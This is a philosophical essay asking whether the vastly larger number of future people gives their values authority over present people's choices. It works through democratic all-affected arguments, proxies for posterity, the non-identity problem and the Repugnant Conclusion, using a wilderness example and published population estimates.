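# Whether the far greater number of future beings gives their values more authority than ours

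## Numbers, values and authority: what is being asked

Philosophers who write about future generations mostly ask about their welfare, such as whether people not yet born can have rights against us, how much we should save for them, and whether a harm matters less because it comes later. A separate question concerns what those people will value. If civilisation lasts, future people, and perhaps minds running on computers, will greatly outnumber everyone alive today, and they may disagree with us about what makes a world good. In many disputes the larger group gets its way, and people usually think this is fair. It is much less clear whether this is fair when the larger group lives later and its membership depends on the smaller group's choices.

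Suppose 8 billion people are alive, about as many as now, and they value keeping a great wilderness. Over the following millennia they will have 8 trillion descendants, a thousand for each of them, who would rather have the wilderness built over. Nobody's comfort depends on the choice. The descendants have enough homes elsewhere, but they think a continent of fine buildings is better than a continent of forest. Most of the 8 billion will never see the forest but want it to be there anyway. Whose view should decide whether the built-over future is a good one?

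"Authority" here means a claim to settle a question, which is different from the power to settle it. The living have all the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry between generations: we can harm the interests of remote descendants and influence what they come to want, but they can't change how our lives go.

### Interests and values

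A being's interests are whatever makes its own life go better or worse. Its values are what it believes is good or right, including in matters that don't affect its own life. A girl born in the year 5000 will have an interest in clean water even if she never thinks about it. If she believes that a forest should be left standing on a planet she will never visit, that belief is one of her values. Some beings, such as calves, have interests but no values. They can suffer, but they have no opinions about which futures are good.

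We are in a much better position to know about the girl's interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can ascribe a right to subsistence to future people without knowing who they will be, because they will share the ordinary features of human beings. However, we do not know their particular preferences.

The descendants' greater numbers might give them three things. The first is more weight for their interests, since far more can go well or badly in 8 trillion lives than in 8 billion. The second is a larger share in the decision, as in an election, where a larger group has more votes. The third and most ambitious is authority for their values as the standard for judging the outcome. A built-over continent would then be a good outcome because most of the people who ever live think it is.

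The least controversial claim is that future people's interests deserve weight. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) observes that most people accept a moral duty to consider future generations' interests, and that most philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it lies in the future. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral priorities of our time, builds on this. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the standard statement of the view, equates value with total welfare for most of its calculations and multiplies by the number of people who might exist. These calculations don't require knowing what future people will consider good.

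Someone can accept all of this and still deny that the descendants' values set the standard. Suppose the 8 trillion believe that a long, painful fast every year is noble, but it ruins their health and gives them nothing in return. Someone who gives their interests full weight has a strong reason to spare them the fast, while someone who takes their values as the standard has a reason to make sure they can observe it. The two commitments can conflict, so accepting one does not mean accepting the other. To weigh interests, a person must already have their own view of what is good for a being and how much that matters compared with other things, such as forests. A larger population means more welfare to add up, but it does not establish that welfare is what should be added up.

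Some philosophers, however, hold that a person's life goes better whenever the world is as that person wants it to be, even if the person never finds out. On that theory most values become interests, and leaving the wilderness alone would do each of the 8 trillion a small harm. This is the most tempting way to get from weight for interests to authority for values, and the aggregative argument tries to use it. But even on this theory, each descendant's wish is only one consideration to be weighed against others, and it counts only because of a theory of welfare that the descendants themselves may well reject.

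Having a share in a decision also does not mean setting the standard by which it is judged. A citizen who votes against a motorway and loses can accept without contradiction that the council is now entitled to build it, and still think it a mistake.

### Three senses of authority

The citizen's position makes sense because "authority" has more than one meaning, and three of them matter here.

The first kind of authority is a right to decide. The owner of a house may paint the door orange, and the neighbours should not interfere even if they are right that it will look bad. If the 8 trillion had this kind of authority over the wilderness, we would wrong them by overriding their decision, whatever its merits.

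In a second sense, values have authority if they are the correct standard. Whether a soup is too salty for your taste, for example, depends only on your palate. If the descendants' values had this status, the built-over future would be good because the descendants favour it, and our disagreement would be an error.

In a third sense, people have authority when their judgment is good evidence of the correct standard. A doctor's opinion that a bone is broken gives the patient good reason to believe it, though the opinion doesn't make it true. If the descendants had this kind of authority, their preference for building would give us a reason to doubt our attachment to the forest. The strength of that reason would depend on how reliable they are, and we could still be right.

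Numbers matter differently in each case. Where people have a right to decide, numbers matter through the voting rule, and a majority can be entitled to win even when it is mistaken. If agreement is evidence, its strength depends on how reliable the people who agree are and whether they have judged for themselves. A thousand people repeating one newspaper's claim add little evidence beyond the newspaper's own report. Numbers bear on the correct standard only if what is good depends on how many people favour it. A philosopher who thinks that facts about goodness hold whatever anyone believes can grant the descendants a vote and listen to them with respect, without thinking that their approval makes anything good.

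### How many people there might be

A ratio of a thousand to one is low compared with published estimates. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cautiously assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Newberry takes a million years as a reasonable expected lifespan for our species, based on the lifespans of other mammal species and earlier hominins and on how long we have already survived natural dangers. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion by 2100. If that figure holds steady and each century counts as 11 billion lives, there will be roughly 100 trillion future lives, or about 12,000 for every person now alive. (This method in effect allots each life a hundred years, so shorter lives would raise the total.) At the same rate, the 8 trillion descendants in the wilderness case would all have lived and died within about 73,000 years.

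The totals rise steeply if people settle space, or if digital minds are possible and matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill take the following scenarios from Newberry, with the totals rounded to powers of ten. They use "human" to cover any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
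| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future beings is 10²⁴, and they say that any reasonable figure must be at least that high. They also run their argument on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and on a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds. Oxford University Press published their essay in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*. Schmidt and Barrett, summarising a later draft than the 2021 one, report the same 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and a range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ for the wider scenarios. Schmidt and Barrett add that readers should treat all such numbers very cautiously.

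These are expected numbers, or probability-weighted averages over possible futures, and a few enormous possibilities dominate them. A one-in-ten-thousand credence that biological humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average. A person could therefore accept the main estimate of 10²⁴ and still think it likely that humanity will die out within a thousand years. Newberry's own overall figure is about 10³⁰. Newberry still reports 10²⁸ for a sceptic who gives settlement of the Solar System one chance in 10,000, rules out anything wider and expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. That looks like a slip in what Newberry calls a working draft, since the inputs listed for the sceptic multiply to something nearer 10²³. Either figure is vast, but almost all of it comes from the one chance in 10,000 that humanity settles the Solar System.

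Other researchers expect far fewer people. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) argue that birth rates already normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster, and to lower levels, than most people realise. Their projection comes to 30 billion future humans, fewer than four for each person now living, according to *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a later summary, *Depopulation and longtermism*, Geruso writes that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves.

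The total number of future people depends more on how long humanity lasts than on how many people are alive at any one time, as Our World in Data notes. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted a model to past population growth and concluded that Earth might be able to support at most 2.5 billion people. Using that figure in Newberry's Earthbound calculation cuts the total to about a quarter, which still leaves some 25 trillion. People alive now may also have more influence over how long humanity lasts than over the size of its population.

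The large estimates of future lives depend on the risk of extinction dropping very low and staying there. Newberry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 17% chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. If any such catastrophe meant extinction, but the danger passed after that century, the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives would fall by only 17%. If the same danger returned every century, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries, and at 11 billion lives per century only some 60 billion people would follow us. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the risk will drop very low and stay there after a dangerous century or so. Schmidt and Barrett call it controversial. If the expected future is large, small changes in near-term risk change it a great deal. On Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a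 millionth of a percentage point adds a million lives in expectation.

### Contingent and necessary people

Present choices affect which people will exist as well as how many. Contingent people will exist only if a certain choice is made; necessary people will exist whichever way the choice goes. Everyone now alive is a necessary person with respect to the decision about the wilderness. But suppose that an engineer moves there to plan the new city, meets a surveyor, and has a son with her. The son is a contingent person with respect to that decision, because if the forest had stayed his parents would never have met. (With respect to choices that people make after his birth, he is a necessary person like anyone else.)

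This happens all the time, mostly by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Erasmus Programme, which has sent more than three million European students abroad since 1987. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may have resulted from it, most of whom would very probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. Any policy that changes who meets whom, or when they conceive, changes who is born, and those people have children of their own. After enough centuries, the future with the city and the future with the forest might have hardly anyone in common. The 8 trillion who would rather build may exist only because somebody built, and keeping the forest might lead to different people, in different numbers and with different opinions.

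### Three arguments from numbers

There are three arguments that the greater number of future people gives their values more authority. The democratic argument is that everyone relevantly affected by a decision should have influence over it (the all-affected principle), so the 8 trillion should have most of the say. The aggregative argument is that the better of two futures is the one that satisfies more preferences or wins more endorsements, added up across everyone who ever lives, so the majority's values are decisive. The epistemic argument is that our descendants' verdict is more likely than ours to be correct, because there will be more of them and they will have more history to learn from.

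## The democratic argument: a say for everyone affected

If a town plans to divert a river, most people would agree that the farmers downstream should have a say, even if they live outside the town. The democratic argument applies the same idea to people who live later. It has six steps:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it in proportion to their stake, meaning how much better or worse the decision could make things for them.
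2. Choices made now affect future beings.
3. Added together, the stakes of future beings are greater than ours.
4. Proxies can speak for beings who cannot take part themselves.
5. Through their proxies, future beings should therefore have the larger say in choices made now.
6. Their values should therefore be the standard for judging which futures are good.

### Who votes on who votes

Step 1 is a version of the all-affected principle. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave one of its earliest statements in 1970, writing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. In a paper in Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius lists many later versions, some of which give people a vote and others only a voice. Dahl saw how far the principle might reach. Robert Goodin recalls in the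 same collection that a friend in Latin America told Dahl, half seriously, that people there should take part in United States elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl advised readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

The question of who should belong to the electorate is known as the boundary problem, and Frederick Whelan wrote the classic paper on it in 1983. People could vote on who belongs, but someone must already have settled who may take part in that vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (Tännsjö 2007) quotes Whelan's conclusion that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes by itself. The wilderness case has the same difficulty. If only the 8 billion people now alive vote on whether to admit their descendants, they are deciding whether to give up their own power, but letting the descendants vote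 too would already treat them as members.

Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooks the difference between a decision method, which needs voters before it can start, and an ideal of how to share influence. Such an ideal can be right or wrong whether or not anyone has voted on it, and real institutions can meet it to different degrees. Tännsjö agrees. The reply seems correct, but it makes step 1 a moral claim like any other, which needs moral arguments to support it.

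Goodin's 2007 version of the principle is much wider than Dahl's. As Zwarthoed (2018) quotes it in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, the right to participate belongs to everyone whose interests any possible decision, under any possible agenda, would probably affect. It is this wide because the people a decision affects depend on which proposals come up, and that depends partly on who already participates. The 8 billion, for example, might never put the wilderness to a vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries around democratic units, which was its original purpose. That isn't a problem for the democratic argument, which calls for including nearly everybody.

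### Influence in proportion to stakes

Giving everyone affected a say does not settle how much influence each should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. People with no stake get no vote, which is why a village, not the whole country, should decide its own affairs. The same principle protects individual rights. Where only one person has a stake, as with her own thoughts or body, she alone should decide.

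Suppose a village of 100 people is voting on a new road. The road would add one unit of well-being for each of 60 villagers and remove three units for each of the other 40. It wins by 60 to 40 on a simple count, but loses by 120 to 60 if votes are weighted by each voter's stake. The weighted vote also leads to the outcome with more total well-being, since the road would add 60 units and remove 120.

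Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this holds in general. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well person *i*'s interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that can give extra importance to those who are worse off. Person *i*'s vote between *x* and *y* has weight |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ) always wins the weighted vote, because *x* beats *y* when the total gains of those who do better under *x*, measured by *f*, exceed the total losses of those who do worse.

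With weights like these, the descendants' numbers are very powerful. There are a thousand of them for each of us in the wilderness case, so they outweigh us as soon as each has more than a thousandth of a living person's stake. On Newberry's Earthbound estimate, a twelve-thousandth would do. Step 3 is therefore easy to accept for decisions about the climate or nuclear waste, provided that such decisions affect remote descendants at all. (Tännsjö denies that they do, because most of those people would never exist if we decided otherwise.)

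Step 3 is much harder to accept in the wilderness case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by people's interests, understood as human flourishing, and say that strong feelings about an issue do not earn anyone extra power. No descendant's home or comfort depends on whether the forest stays. If each of the 8 trillion has a stake of zero, their total stake is also zero. The argument therefore gives the descendants no votes when they merely disagree with us about what makes a world good, though it gives them most of the votes when their lives are at issue.

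The wilderness case stipulates that all the descendants want to build, but real people spread over 73,000 years would surely disagree about many things, and if they split evenly, the living could decide the result. Other ways of weighting votes would weaken the descendants' influence further. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that everyone should have the same total voting power and be free to divide it among decisions. Someone born 50,000 years from now would need most of theirs for the decisions of their own time. Still, the descendants would win if each of them used just over a thousandth as much voting power on the wilderness as each of us did.

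### Subjection and a shared world

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a decision, as people are subject to a law. Bengtson (2020), in *Who Should Decide?*, illustrates the difference with two examples. Pollution drifting across a border affects the neighbours without making them subject to anything. A resident without a car is subject to parking rules, even though they make no difference to her.

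Whether this principle covers future people is disputed. Zwarthoed reports Ludvig Beckman's argument that our laws do not determine the legal position of future generations, because each generation can change the laws it inherits. Bengtson thinks that some decisions subject them anyway. For example, a parliament might require everyone born after a certain date to do a year of military service at 19, for the good of their character. A later parliament could repeal that law in time, but might find a constitutional rule much harder to remove.

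The all-subjected principle gives an odd result in the wilderness case. The descendants could claim a say if we passed a constitutional ban on building, because they would be subject to it, but not if we cleared the forest, because that would not give them any orders. Yet restoring a cleared forest is much harder than repealing a law. So subjection is at best part of why people should have a say.

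The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes on different grounds. He defines a common world as one in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. People who share courts, schools and laws often live in one. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that people in a common world have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, which makes equal votes a just way to decide. We do not share a common world with the 8 trillion, because hardly any of our fundamental interests depend on what they do, even though many of theirs depend on what we do.

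This does not show that they should have no say, because Christiano treats a common world as sufficient but not necessary for democratic decision-making. He also rejects Holder's (2011) conclusion in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In* that peoples in entirely separate common worlds would have no moral need to include each other in their decisions. One could even argue that the descendants' complete dependence on us makes their claim stronger. But dependent people most need protection, and votes are only one way to provide it. Christiano thinks no majority has the authority to violate basic rights. A constitution that secured clean water for the people of the year 5000 would protect them without giving them votes, and it would do so equally well whether there were a thousand of them or a trillion.

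### Seats for posterity

Several philosophers have nevertheless tried to design a vote for future people. In 1983, Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of posterity. Andrew Dobson developed the idea in 1996. According to Zwarthoed, he wanted citizens with a strong concern for environmental sustainability to stand in for the future electorate. They would choose representatives from among themselves, and these representatives would have the same law-making powers as other legislators. Dobson considered taking away these citizens' ordinary votes so that nobody would vote twice.

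Kristian Ekeli objected that environmentalists have too narrow a range of views to speak for everyone who will ever live. Under his own 2005 scheme, all citizens would have a second vote, for parties founded to protect future generations. These parties would hold about 5% of the seats, and a large enough majority of their representatives could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave it to the whole electorate to represent future generations.

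None of these schemes gives future people influence in proportion to their number. If a parliament divided its seats by headcount, the living would have one seat in 1,001. Zwarthoed notes the worry that "one voice, one vote" would give the future far too much priority over the present, and says that we need some further justification for giving future people less influence. Ekeli's main reason for reserving seats is that they would make legislators explain themselves to someone who speaks for the future. That reason does not depend on how many future people there are, because a few well-informed members could serve this purpose for a billion descendants or a trillion.

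The usual objection to reserved seats is that nobody can hold the representatives to account. In an ordinary democracy, voters choose their representatives, tell them what they want and watch what they do, but future people can do none of these. Tännsjö therefore thinks the idea cannot work on the ordinary meaning of representation. Kavka and Warren compared the representatives to lawyers and trustees who act for unborn heirs, but Tännsjö finds the comparison unconvincing in a discussion of political democracy.

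Zwarthoed offers a better reply, borrowed from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. We often rely on careful selection instead of close supervision, for example when we appoint judges or hire nannies, and we could choose representatives of the future the same way. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations must have a strong record in environmental law and may not hold another job or political office. A sceptic can object that present people would do the choosing. If they don't care enough about the future, they can't be trusted to pick good representatives, and if they do, the representatives are unnecessary. But people's concern for the future is not fixed, and Ekeli expects it to grow through the debates that such representatives start.

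Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, make the most recent case for proxies, with climate policy in mind. They argue that most theories of democracy, if not all, include the all-affected principle, and that it therefore supports extending the electorate to future generations through proxies. They also look to human rights for guidance on climate law. This helps with the problem of accountability, because living people can check a proxy's record against a public list of rights even though the proxy's constituents cannot.

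However, such a list covers only interests, like food and health. Nobody alive can check a proxy's claim that people in the year 5000 will prefer fine buildings to forests, and the claim might only reflect the proxy's own taste. Step 4 is therefore plausible for interests but doubtful for values.

Even for interests, it is not clear what voting adds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that if we could measure stakes precisely, we would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. They answer that we may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option is better for them, which their votes can show. But a proxy for someone unborn has to work out both how much the decision matters to that person and which option is better for them. Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, imagines perfect proxies, "guardian angels" who always vote for whatever best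 serves the interests of the person in their charge. If each angel's vote is weighted by that person's stake, counting the votes is just a way of adding up welfare. Step 5 would then restate in terms of voting what most people who care about the future already accept, that future people's interests should get their full weight.

### The votes of the dead

If numbers across time give future people a say, they would seem to give past people one too. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born. Roughly 109 billion of them are dead, nearly 14 for each person now living. If most of the dead would have wanted us to maintain their temples and make offerings to their gods, and we wanted to spend the money on hospitals instead, they would outvote us in a simple count across time.

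Bengtson argues that the all-affected principle gives the dead a claim to be included if they can be affected. Most philosophers think that people can be harmed after their death, for example by slander or a broken promise. The law can also affect the dead. Steve Jobs received 141 patents after he died, so a decision about patent law could change his legal position.

Representing the dead is also easier in practice than representing future people. Bengtson points out that the dead, unlike people who do not exist yet, had the chance to say what they wanted. We already follow wills, and a person could similarly leave instructions for a trustee to vote on their behalf in future elections. Bengtson also describes a weaker arrangement, in which a third of the legislators could delay a bill or demand a referendum if it conflicted seriously with the wishes of the dead. Anyone who accepts proxies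 for the unborn, who have left no instructions, can hardly reject proxies for the dead on the grounds that the dead are absent.

The dead had no say in decisions made after they died, just as future people have no say in decisions made before their birth. A defender of the democratic argument might say that the dead have had their turn. But if a turn in one's own lifetime is enough, future people will have theirs too and need no proxies now.

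A more promising answer is that the dead have little or nothing at stake, since nothing can now improve or spoil their experience, while the unborn will drink the water and breathe the air that we leave them. That is a good reason to treat the two groups differently. But a descendant who lives far from the wilderness, and whose life would be the same with or without it, would not feel the difference if we ignored their wishes about it either. So a defender who excludes our ancestors' values by counting only effects on people's lives must exclude our descendants' values too.

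The defender could instead let everyone vote, including the dead. The 8 trillion future people would still easily outnumber the 109 billion people who have died so far, but they would not govern themselves. Halfway through their 73,000 years, about 4 trillion of them would be dead, about 4 trillion unborn, and only some 11 billion alive. The dead and unborn could outvote any living generation on every question where absent people's wishes counted.

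Bengtson rejects both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles. A common argument for including people is that it makes them self-governing, but in a large electorate each voter gains a tiny share of control over everyone else and gives up much of the control over their own life. This objection works better against one person's claim to a vote than against the claim of a whole class of people, who could change the result together. Bengtson explores the alternative that democracy is valuable because it is part of how people in a community relate to each other as equals. On that view, neither the dead nor the unborn should be included in our decisions, however many of them there are.

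### From a say to a standard

Suppose that all these problems are solved, and that guardian angels acting as perfect proxies for the 8 trillion descendants hold most of the votes. Suppose also that 6 trillion of the descendants think the harmful yearly fast is noble and want everyone to keep it, including the 2 trillion who would rather eat. The angels vote for the interests of the people in their charge, and the fast is bad for all 8 trillion, so all their angels would vote to discourage it. The descendants would have the larger say, but most of them would consider the result wrong.

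The 6 trillion also have preferences about how other people live, which philosophers and economists call nosy preferences. These do not usually entitle anyone to a vote. An essay in Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's example of four men who want to marry the same woman. Each has a great deal at stake, but only she may decide whom to marry. If even the suitors have no vote, neither does a neighbour who merely disapproves of the match. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that letting others decide what a person must think or where she must live would blatantly violate their principle. A preference about a forest that one will never visit is less intrusive than a preference about someone else's marriage or meals, but it gives a person no greater stake.

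In real elections, however, people often vote on their values. People who don't hunt, for example, vote on whether to ban fox hunting. Christiano expects citizens to pursue their own ideas of justice and the common good, and he thinks they have a fundamental interest in having others respect their judgment about these. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also accept that people have an interest in being recognised as moral agents. A defender of the democratic argument could therefore claim that ignoring the descendants' values would itself harm their interests.

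Any such rule must also apply to the living. Most of the 8 billion will never see the forest either, so their wish to keep it is the same kind of preference as the descendants' wish to build. The democratic argument doesn't apply to the wilderness if neither preference counts, and the descendants win by a thousand to one if both count equally.

Even then the descendants would only have won the right to decide, and the living, like the citizen who lost the vote on the motorway, could still think the decision mistaken. On Christiano's account, people should have equal votes because they disagree about justice and need to settle what to do in a way that treats them all as equals. The essay in Fung and Gray's collection makes a related point about immigration, that a community can include everyone who ought to be included and still make an unjust decision. Tännsjö defends the all-affected principle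 as a way of adding up interests, but thinks it has a limited role in moral decisions about the future. For those decisions he prefers to see democracy as a way of finding the right answer, in which case the descendants' votes would only be evidence of what is good.

Step 6 can also undermine step 1. Suppose the 8 trillion believe that only a small priesthood should have any influence over decisions, however much is at stake for everyone else. If their values are the standard, the all-affected principle is wrong and the argument loses its first premise. Anyone who wants to keep that premise must hold at least one value that the descendants could not overturn, however many rejected it.

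## Voters whose existence depends on the vote

The democratic argument counts the 8 trillion descendants as if they were already voters, but the decision about the wilderness helps determine who they will be, and perhaps how many. An ordinary election can change voters' lives, but it doesn't create the voters. If a decision creates most of the people whose votes would justify it, their number seems more a result of the decision than a reason for it.

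### Whether we affect distant people at all

Derek Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem. *Persons in Prospect* illustrates it with people in the twenty-second century who have to walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted fuel. They can't complain that we should have saved some for them, because if we had turned down our thermostats and showered less often, different couples would have conceived different children, and these people would never have been born.

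Tännsjö uses this problem to defend the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. That seems impossible if our decisions affect people who are not born yet. Tännsjö argues that political decisions do not affect people who live more than a few generations from now. He doesn't think we can solve the difficulty by including only the affected people who are available, because that would bias the decision in their favour, and it might be better to include nobody.

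Parfit thought that if a country chose between two economic policies, nobody living there three centuries later would have been born if it had chosen the other. Tännsjö allows that a few people in some isolated place might be born under either policy, but a policy that left their births unchanged would probably have little effect on them. Everyone else who will live owes their existence to the chosen policy, so it has not made them better or worse off than they would have been without it. The people who would have lived under the other policy never exist, so nothing happens to them.

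An obvious objection is that anyone living near buried nuclear waste will want clean water, whoever they turn out to be. Tännsjö replies that each of them, if their life is worth living, should be glad that we buried the waste as carelessly as we did, because otherwise they would not exist. If none of them individually has an interest in our having acted differently, they can't have a common interest in it. He still believes that careless disposal is wrong, but he thinks the explanation must be impersonal, for example that it leaves less happiness in the world.

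Sometimes nobody seems to have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* considers parents who could each have had a taller, cleverer child with somebody else, but who don't seem to have wronged the child they had. Leaking waste is harder to excuse, because if it makes a woman ill in the year 5000, most people would say that our decision affected her, even if she would not have been born without that decision. Tännsjö mentions a proposal by Lukas Meyer that would support them. It holds that we harm people if we cause them to exist below a certain standard of living. Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, finds strong moral reasons against creating someone with a poor life when we could have created a much happier person, but he rejects the view that this harms either the actual child or the child who was never born.

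So the second step of the democratic argument, that choices made now affect future beings, needs a broader meaning of "affect" than Tännsjö's. A broader meaning seems reasonable, but if creating people counts as affecting them, we need to know which of the people we might create should have a vote.

### Ten billion or eleven billion

Tännsjö tests this with a choice between two policies. Under policy A, ten billion people will live very happy lives. Under policy B, eleven billion different people will have lives barely worth living.

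If only the people who will actually exist have representatives, the representatives will approve of whatever we do. If we choose A, they will report that ten billion people are delighted, and if we choose B, that eleven billion are glad to be alive. We could then do as we liked, which Tännsjö thinks is the wrong answer. If everyone who might exist has a representative, B wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion, which he thinks is worse.

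Weighting the votes by what each voter has at stake reverses the result. Suppose that a very happy life has a welfare of 90, a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1, and never existing counts as zero. Policy A then gets 900 billion votes and B gets 11 billion. But the same weights would favour B if its population were large enough, which leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2003) defines this in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* as the claim that, for any outcome in which everyone has very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. Borrowing from Parfit, Arrhenius describes a life with very low positive welfare as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

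Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, though he knows many people do not. He still thinks this way of representing possible people is too fanciful.

### The guardian angels' sum

Arrhenius shows, in his chapter of Bowman's collection, that Tännsjö's result is no accident. He extends Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem about weighted votes to cases where the population itself depends on the decision, using the guardian angels described earlier. He makes six assumptions:

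1. Each person who can vote has a vote weighted by their stake.
2. Each future person, and each living person who cannot vote, has a guardian angel whose vote carries the weight of that person's stake.
3. A person's stake in the choice between outcomes *A* and *B* is |*I*(*A*) − *I*(*B*)|, where *I* measures how well their interests fare. The scale allows comparisons between people and has a fixed zero.
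4. If a person exists in only one of the outcomes, their stake is the size of *I* in that outcome.
5. People vote for the outcome that is better for them. (The angels already do this for the people in their charge.)
6. A weighted majority decides between each pair of outcomes.

He also assumes, for now, that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. An angel therefore votes for an outcome if its charge would have a good life in it, and against it if that life would be miserable.

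The proof works as it does for a fixed population, once *I* is set at zero for anyone who doesn't exist in an outcome. Each person *i* then adds *I*ᵢ(*A*) − *I*ᵢ(*B*) to *A*'s lead, which is a negative amount if they do better under *B*. Adding these up gives:

votes for *A* − votes for *B* = Σ*I*ᵢ(*A*) − Σ*I*ᵢ(*B*)

*A* therefore wins exactly when it contains more total welfare, which is how total utilitarianism ranks outcomes.

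Ten billion people with a welfare of 90 have 900 billion votes, so any population of more than 900 billion with a welfare of 1 will outvote them. The votes of people already alive can raise the number needed but can't prevent this. If 8 billion living people would have a welfare of 90 under *A* and 40 under *B*, they add 50 votes each, or 400 billion, to *A*'s total. *B* then needs more than 1.3 trillion people with a welfare of 1. The wilderness case has 8 trillion, and the Earthbound estimate for the real future is about 100 trillion.

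Giving extra weight to the worse off, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow, makes the problem more severe. If each person's number of votes is the square root of their welfare, for example, someone with a welfare of 90 gets about 9.5 votes and someone with a welfare of 1 still gets one. About 95 billion people with lives barely worth living could then outvote the ten billion happy ones.

Arrhenius says the theorem can be taken as a refutation of this kind of representation, if one finds the Repugnant Conclusion absurd, or as a new argument for that conclusion, if one trusts the democratic premises. Either way, the vote now gives future people's interests their full weight and also counts creating a happy person as an improvement on a par with making an existing person happier. Many people who care about future generations would reject that equivalence.

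### Whether it can be better to exist

The theorem depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. The philosopher John Broome argues that it can't. If it were better for the engineer's son to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for him. But if he had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for, so living can't be better for him than never having lived.

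Spencer (2021), in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, rejects this argument's assumption that if one world is better for someone than another, it would be better for them whichever of the two had come about. Spencer compares interests with preferences. A miserable man can wish he had never been born, even though he would have had no wishes if he hadn't been. In the same way, a world without him might serve the interests he actually has better than this world does. This reply is plausible, but Broome's supporters can say that a comparison that holds in only one of the two worlds isn't really a comparison of what is good for him.

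If Broome is right, contingent people have no stake in whether they exist, so their angels have no reason to prefer either outcome, and only necessary people's votes count. In the example above, the 8 billion living people would win by 400 billion votes to none, even against 100 trillion possible people. Since most future people are contingent, their greater numbers would count for almost nothing, and Arrhenius expects that the present generation would usually get its way.

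This has consequences that are hard to accept. In what Arrhenius calls the Energy Policy Case, a new energy system would slightly improve the lives of people now alive, but its waste would make a later population miserable. Without the system, different people would live in the future and have very good lives. If each of the 8 billion living people would gain one unit, the system wins by 8 billion votes to none, however many people it makes miserable, because those people would not exist without it.

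Ignoring contingent people can also make it impossible to rank outcomes. Arrhenius gives a case with three groups, *x*, *y* and *z*, only two of which exist in each outcome. The numbers below are illustrative and apply to groups of equal size.

| Group | Welfare in A | Welfare in B | Welfare in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| *y* | 5 | 10 | does not exist |
| *z* | does not exist | 5 | 10 |

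Only *y* exists in both A and B, and *y* does better in B, so B beats A. Only *z* exists in both B and C, and *z* does better in C, so C beats B. But only *x* exists in both C and A, and *x* does better in A, so A beats C, and every outcome loses to another. If all the groups count in every comparison, each outcome has the same total and the three are tied, which seems much more sensible.

A popular compromise holds that a miserable life can be worse for someone than never existing, but a happy life cannot be better. This gives the miserable people in the Energy Policy Case a vote against the energy system. However, the compromise still ranks the three outcomes in a circle, and it still favours the energy system if the people living with the waste have lives just barely worth living. Arrhenius points out that Broome's argument also works against the compromise, because if the miserable people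 had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was better.

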